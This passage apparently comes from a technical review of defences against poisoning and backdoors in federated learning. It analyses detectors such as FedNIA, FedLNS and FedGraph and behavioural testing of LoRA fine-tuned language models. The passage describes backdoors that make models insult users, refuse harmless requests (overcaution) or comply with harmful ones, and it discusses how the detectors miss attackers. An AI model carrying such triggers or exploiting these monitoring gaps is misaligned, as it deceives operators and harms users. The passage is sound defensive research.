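In the main image tests, honest clients made five passes over their data and malicious ones made ten. Longer training also changes a model's outputs, so the detector may have responded to the extra passes as well as the backdoor. If the semantic tests used the same setting, this would help explain how the detector could identify a malicious client using ordinary images when at most 63 cars had been relabelled. An honest client trained for ten passes would have been a useful control.

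The text tests avoid this problem because every client made one pass, but the backdoors there did enough damage that an operator would have noticed it without comparing clients. On AG News with four malicious clients, accuracy averaged over even and uneven data was 49% under FedAvg and 77% with the detector.

Uneven data had little effect on the error rates, but the data were only mildly uneven. Zhang and colleagues split them among clients using a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.9, which gives most clients at least a few examples of nearly every class. They did not test a split as uneven as the one McMahan and colleagues used, which gave most clients only two digits. With such a split, an honest model could easily look isolated. *FedSurrogate* (2026) attributes the high false-positive rates of existing detectors to uneven (non-IID) data.

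The detector needs each client's separate model, so it does not work with ordinary secure aggregation. It also needs an honest majority of clients and clean images similar to the clients' own. If the server has another way to make sure the images cover all the classes, they don't need labels, which makes them easier to obtain than a full test set.

Zhang and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows how the detector works. They argue that a malicious client whose outputs stayed close enough to honest ones would have a negligible effect on the global model. This is plausible for a backdoor with broad side effects, but a change confined to green cars may have little effect on other cars. The constrained attack does not test their argument either, because it limited the distance between updates, not the distances the detector measures.

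### Noise instead of clean images

A server without any suitable images can feed the models random noise. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025), in *FedNIA*, look at the activations this produces, which are the numbers that each layer of a network computes. In every round, the server

1. generates 100 inputs of Gaussian noise, each the size of a real image,
2. runs them through every client's model and averages each model's activations over the 100 inputs,
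3. does the same with the current global model and trains an autoencoder to reconstruct the result,
4. reconstructs each client's activations with this autoencoder and records the error, and
5. excludes clients whose error is more than two standard deviations above the average.

The autoencoder has a separate part for each layer, and its training weights all layers equally so that large ones do not dominate. Clients do no extra work, but the server again needs each client's individual model.

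A malicious client should have a large error because its model responds differently from the global model. Hallaji and colleagues support this with an approximation in which the change in activations is proportional to the client's update. The method therefore measures how much an update changes the model's response to noise. Honest clients with unusual data can also produce large changes, so the method has the same basic difficulty as defences that compare updates directly.

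Hallaji and colleagues tested FedNIA on handwritten characters, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 50 clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, which makes the data more uneven than in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Between 2% and 20% of the clients were malicious. FedNIA ranked first against every type of attack, but its advantage was not statistically significant over FLAME for label flipping or over RFA (a rule based on the median of the updates) for backdoors. All the backdoors used artificial patterns, so the tests do not show whether noise would reveal a model that mislabels green cars.

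The exclusion rule limits how many malicious clients FedNIA can stop. Suppose 40 honest clients have an error of 1 and ten malicious ones have an error of 6. The average and the standard deviation are both 2, so the threshold, two standard deviations above the average, is 6 and all ten pass. If their error were 101, the threshold would rise to 101 and they would still pass. By Cantelli's inequality, which Hallaji and colleagues cite in support of their threshold, fewer than 20% of any set of numbers can lie more than two standard deviations above the average. With ten malicious clients out of 50, at least one therefore gets through in every round.

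A lower threshold would catch more malicious clients but also exclude more honest ones, as Hallaji and colleagues found when they tried one standard deviation. Even at two standard deviations, the rule excludes about one honest client out of 50 per round when there is no attack, if honest errors are normally distributed. If data is uneven across clients, the rule could exclude the same client each time.

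Other detectors require the server to have different information. In *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026), the server trains each client's model to do worse on clean, labelled images and compares how the losses respond. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) describes a method that needs no clean data but compares each client's update with its earlier ones, so the server must be able to recognise each client from one round to the next.

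FedNIA's test against adaptive attackers was also limited, because those attackers did not know which defence the server used. Hallaji and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced attackers or extremely uneven data could defeat FedNIA.

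## Language models fine-tuned across clients: detection without class labels

An operator can check a classifier class by class, but a language model that answers questions has no set of classes to check. Poisoning might make it give hostile answers whenever a user mentions a certain company, or comply with dangerous requests it used to refuse, while its other answers stay the same.

### Training a small part of a large model

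Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Large Language Models*, explain that most clients lack the resources to train a large model from scratch, so federated projects mainly fine-tune an existing one, training it further on the clients' own texts. If fine-tuning changes every parameter, clients still have to send billions of numbers in each round.

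A common solution is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original model and trains small additions to some of its weight matrices. Where a frozen matrix W would turn the input x into Wx, the layer now produces

Wx + BAx

B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, then W has 16.8 million entries but B and A together have only 262,144. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter model this way by training 16.8 million parameters, or 0.25% of the total. Clients send only these small matrices, and the server averages them.

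Because of this, two clients can make the same change to a layer and still send updates that look different. Suppose a layer has one input and one output, and one client returns B = 1 and A = 3 while another returns B = 3 and A = 1. Both change the layer by BA = 3, but the cosine between (1, 3) and (3, 1) is only 0.6. (Averaging the two factors separately gives 2 × 2 = 4, which matches neither client's change.) Clients start each round from the same B and A, so in practice their factors probably differ less than this.

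### How little mean loss moves

The standard metric that needs no class labels is a language model's mean next-token loss on test texts, or its perplexity, which is e raised to that loss. A narrow change in the model barely affects either measure, just as it barely affects overall accuracy. Both also fail to show what the model would write itself, because they only measure how well it predicts a given answer.

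Suppose a test set has 10,000 prompts, each with a correct answer of 200 tokens and an average loss of 1.20 per token. Poisoning then changes the model's behaviour on 1% of the prompts, so that it complies where it should refuse. The two kinds of answer differ most in their opening words. Once the test supplies the opening of the refusal, the model may predict the rest about as well as before. The table compares that case, with the loss on the first five tokens rising to 6.0, with one in which every token becomes harder to predict:

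| | Loss on the affected 1% | Mean loss over all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 1.20 | 1.200 |
| First five tokens rise to 6.0 | 1.32 | 1.201 |
| All 200 tokens rise to 3.0 | 3.00 | 1.218 |

If loss varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean over 10,000 prompts has a standard error of 0.005, about four times the change in the second row. Testing both models on the same prompts removes much of that error, but a round of fine-tuning by honest clients could easily move the mean by more than 0.001.

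Treating each token as a class and separating the loss by token doesn't help much either, because a hostile answer about one company uses the same words as hostile passages elsewhere. The operator would have to separate results by the prompt's topic, and nobody has a complete list of topics.

### FedLNS: changes in the normalisation layers

One alternative is to look for clients whose training had an unusual effect inside the model. Li, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FedLNS*, examine only the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network at a steady scale. For each token, such a layer typically subtracts the average of the features and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each standardised feature x̂ by a trained parameter γ and adds another, b:

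output = γx̂ + b

A typical language model block with 256 features, the number in Li and colleagues' models, has about 1,000 of these parameters and nearly 800,000 others.

The gradient suggests why they might react to wrong targets. For the last normalisation layer, the gradient of b is Uᵀ(p − e_y), where U is the matrix that turns features into token scores and p − e_y is the same error vector as in the clothing classifier example. A trained model predicts each token about as often as it occurs, so over many correct targets the errors largely cancel. If a client replaces the targets with random tokens, the errors no longer cancel, and every position pushes b in roughly the same direction, towards making common words less likely and rare words more likely.

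By the same argument, targeted poisoning should produce a much weaker signal, because when a client changes 1% of its answers, 99% of its errors still cancel. Li and colleagues prove that changes in normalisation parameters contribute directly to changes in the model's preference between two tokens. But the proof would work for any other group of trained parameters, so it does not show that normalisation parameters are especially sensitive to poisoning.

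In each round, the server

1. calculates how much each participating client changed the normalisation parameters, and stores the latest result for every client it has seen,
2. finds the median of the stored changes for each parameter, and the median distance from that median,
3. expresses each current client's changes as multiples of that distance,
4. tests whether one or two bell-shaped clusters describe the current clients better, with a penalty for the extra cluster, and
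5. keeps everyone if one cluster suffices, or otherwise only the cluster closer to the medians.

If five clients change a parameter by 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.30, the median is 0.12 and the median distance from it is 0.01. The last client is 18 times that distance from the median, and the others are at most twice that distance from it. The server starts screening clients and updating the global model only after it has seen half the clients, which takes about seven rounds in the tests.

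Li and colleagues trained three small models from scratch, in the styles of GPT, BERT and LLaMA. There were 200 clients, 20 of which took part in each round. Malicious clients replaced every target token with a random one, which is an untargeted attack. These are the perplexities with similar data across clients, averaged over three runs:

| Model and text | FedAvg, no attack | FedAvg, 40% malicious | Multi-Krum, 40% malicious | FedLNS, 40% malicious |
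|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, WikiText | 1,243 | 1,591 | 1,450 | 1,282 |
| BERT-style, Shakespeare | 660 | 795 | 726 | 698 |
| LLaMA-style, Stack Overflow | 213 | 287 | 229 | 217 |

When data were uneven, FedLNS also had the lowest perplexity under attack for all three models, although its lead over FedAvg for the BERT-style model was smaller than the variation between runs.

The FedAvg columns show that mean loss can be insensitive to poisoning. With 40% of clients training on random tokens, the GPT-style model's loss rose only from 7.13 to 7.37. A model that learned a mixture of 60% correct and 40% random targets would still give each correct token at least 60% of its former probability, so its loss could rise by at most −ln(0.6) = 0.51. Since this crude attack added just 0.24, an attack on one topic is unlikely to raise mean loss noticeably.

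Li and colleagues judged FedLNS by the loss, perplexity and uncertainty of the final model, and reported neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate. Their results don't allow a reliable estimate of either. When they forced the server to split the clients into two clusters in every round, the final models were nearly as good as under the normal rule. Perhaps that rule already split the clients almost every time, or perhaps dropping some honest clients hardly worsens perplexity.

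FedLNS also does not transfer directly to LoRA. Standard LoRA freezes the normalisation layers, so every client's change to them would be zero. Clients could train these layers too with little extra overhead, but someone would have to test whether they still reveal poisoning in a model that already writes well. A perplexity of 1,243 means that the GPT-style model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 1,243 equally likely tokens.

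### FedGraph: clients that agree too much

Chen and colleagues' defence does work with LoRA. Like LFighter, it assumes that malicious clients with a shared aim send more similar updates than honest clients do. FedGraph turns this idea into a network of clients in three steps:

1. The server computes the cosine between every two updates and links the two clients if it exceeds 0.8.
2. It describes each client by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two other clients, and how close it is to all the others.
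3. It groups clients with similar descriptions, accepting only a group with more than half of the clients. It excludes everyone outside that group and averages the rest.

The third step does not quite follow from that assumption. Chen and colleagues give two examples, each with four malicious and six honest clients. In one, each malicious client has three links and the honest clients have none, as the theory predicts. In the other, each malicious client has three links but each honest client has five, so the honest clients form the larger linked group. The server excludes the malicious clients in both cases because their descriptions differ from the majority's. FedGraph therefore needs an honest majority whose members all occupy a similar place in the network, whether or not they resemble one another.

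Chen and colleagues tested it with ten clients and three models of about 7 billion parameters each (LLaMA2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). Four of the clients were malicious and poisoned half of their data. The attacks aimed to make the model insult the user, refuse harmless requests, comply with harmful ones, or misjudge the sentiment of film reviews. For each aim, the researchers tried five backdoors, whose triggers were words or phrases added to the prompt.

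The table gives the ASR on LLaMA, averaged over the five backdoors. Each test used 100 prompts.

| Aim | FedAvg, no trigger | FedAvg, trigger | FLAME, trigger | FedGraph, no trigger | FedGraph, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 1.0% | 68.1% | 73.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.4% | 61.3% | 59.5% | 0% | 6.6% |
| Complying with harmful requests | 44.0% | 47.2% | 46.4% | 0.4% | 7.2% |
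| Misjudged sentiment | 45.3% | 71.6% | 76.4% | 40.2% | 40.7% |

Chen and colleagues' claim that FedGraph consistently keeps the ASR below 10% is too strong. The ASR in the last row was still 40%, but the trigger made almost no difference there, so that figure probably reflects how they scored the answers or how poorly the model classified reviews. Three of the 15 individual results in the other rows were also above 10%, the highest at 21%.

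For insults on LLaMA, they also counted which clients each defence excluded:

| Defence | Malicious clients flagged | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 19% | 50% |
| FreqFed | 23% | 52% |
| FedGraph | 95.5% | 2.3% |

FreqFed resembles FLAME but compares the slowly varying (low-frequency) part of each update. Both flagged honest clients more than twice as often as malicious ones. (The first figure is the mean of FLAME's five results, which Chen and colleagues give as 15.9%.) At FLAME's rates, about 3.2 of the four malicious clients and 3.0 of the six honest ones remain in a typical round, which raises the malicious share of the average from 40% to about 52%. RFA, the median-based rule, left an average ASR of 63%. Adding enough random noise to the updates brought the ASR to zero, but the model then wrote gibberish.

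The percentages for FedGraph look more precise than they are. They are consistent with counts over ten rounds of a single run for each backdoor, and a detector that recognises a client in one round will often recognise it in the next. Chen and colleagues report a perplexity of 353 with FedGraph and over 100,000 with the other methods. Both are far too high for a working model of this size, so it is unclear how well the models still handled ordinary text.

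In a separate test, they varied how much of their data the malicious clients poisoned:

| Share of malicious clients' data poisoned | ASR, FedAvg | Malicious clients flagged by FedGraph |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28.3% | 86.5% |
| 40% | 53.1% | 85.5% |
| 60% | 59.1% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 74.8% | 94.0% |

(The paper's text gives 38.3% for the first attack success rate, but the five results behind it average 28.3%.) Stronger attacks were somewhat easier to detect, though without a defence even the weakest succeeded on more than a quarter of prompts.

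### One attacker, or honest clients with similar data

A single malicious client has no other malicious client to resemble. When Chen and colleagues left only one among the ten clients, FedGraph flagged it 30% to 40% of the time and flagged honest clients 8% to 14% of the time. With nine honest clients, about three quarters of the flagged clients would be honest. Chen and colleagues respond that a lone attacker achieves little, since the average ASR was about 10% under FedAvg, but one of the four backdoors reached 37% while the other three failed completely.

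Detection did not improve steadily as the number of malicious clients rose. With two, FedGraph flagged at least 80% of them for every backdoor, but with three, it flagged only 17% for the backdoor triggered by a statement of the current year. In that case, the attack success rate was 34%, compared with 31% without a defence.

FedGraph worked better when honest clients had similar data. When all ten had the same mix of data, it flagged 92% of malicious clients and 3% of honest ones. With the most uneven data, those rates were 85% and 5%. However, Chen and colleagues varied only the mix of short and long texts, not subject, language or style. A hospital's data and a law firm's would probably differ in ways that text length doesn't capture.

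They also did not test a small group of similar honest clients. Suppose three of ten clients are hospitals whose updates have cosines above 0.8 with each other, and no other pair of clients exceeds that threshold. Each hospital then has two links and the other clients have none. Three attackers would produce the same pattern, so the server would exclude all three hospitals. Raising the threshold might help if the hospitals' updates are less similar than attackers' updates are. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a threshold of 0.9 did at least as well as 0.8, but 0.7 lowered detection to 85% and raised false alarms to 8%.

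### When the model stops refusing

The attacks on refusals were easier for an operator to detect than the others. The malicious clients had meant to plant a backdoor, but LLaMA became more willing to comply in general, complying with 44% of harmful requests without the trigger and 47% with it. An operator could have discovered this by sending ordinary harmful requests, without knowing that a trigger existed.

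Ye and colleagues studied this kind of damage in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024). Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on pairs of requests and answers. In their attack, malicious clients trained on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, which cut the share of safe responses by as much as 70%. Existing defences that filter or reweight updates recovered at most 4 percentage points. Ye and colleagues recovered up to 69 points by fine-tuning the model after training on automatically generated examples of safe behaviour.

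Repair doesn't require the server to identify the malicious clients or see their updates, so it is compatible with secure aggregation. But the operator has to know which behavior to repair. Training the model on examples of refusals would restore refusals, but if the model had also been poisoned to insult users after a certain phrase, it would probably keep doing so.

### Tests by topic and type of request

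The nearest substitute for per-class recall is a set of behavioural tests. The operator writes prompts for each topic and each category of harmful request, runs the global model on them, and records how often it responds as it should. The operator then compares these rates with those of the model before federated fine-tuning. Like repair, these tests require access only to the global model.

Detecting a moderate drop in correct refusals requires as many prompts per category as detecting a moderate drop in recall requires samples per class. A collapse like the one in LLaMA is much easier to detect. If the model normally complies with 1% of harmful requests and now complies with 44% in one category, testing 11 prompts per category and raising an alarm at three or more harmful answers would catch the change 93% of the time, with about a 1% chance of any false alarm across 62 categories.

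This calculation assumes that somebody judges every answer correctly. For a classifier, the operator compares two labels, but here a person or another model has to judge whether a paragraph is a refusal or has a hostile tone. If the judge mistakes 5% of refusals for harmful answers, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 1% to nearly 80%. The operator can recheck the few answers that caused an alarm, or measure the judge's error rate on the baseline model and raise the threshold. Fine-tuning on harmless data may also change how often a model refuses, so even a real drop in refusals does not prove poisoning.

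The more serious weakness is that the tests can detect only what somebody thought to test for. In the insult experiments, LLaMA insulted the user in 1% of answers without the trigger and 68% with it. Testing a large set of ordinary prompts would have revealed almost nothing, however carefully the operator divided them by topic. A backdoor tied to a natural topic would be easier to find if the operator tested that topic, but Chen and colleagues did not try one. Even their most topic-like trigger was a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt.

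Adding suspicious phrases to the test prompts extends the search only a little. One of the five backdoors required three separate words in the same prompt. An operator with a list of 1,000 candidate words would have about 166 million combinations of three to try, and the list might not include the right words.
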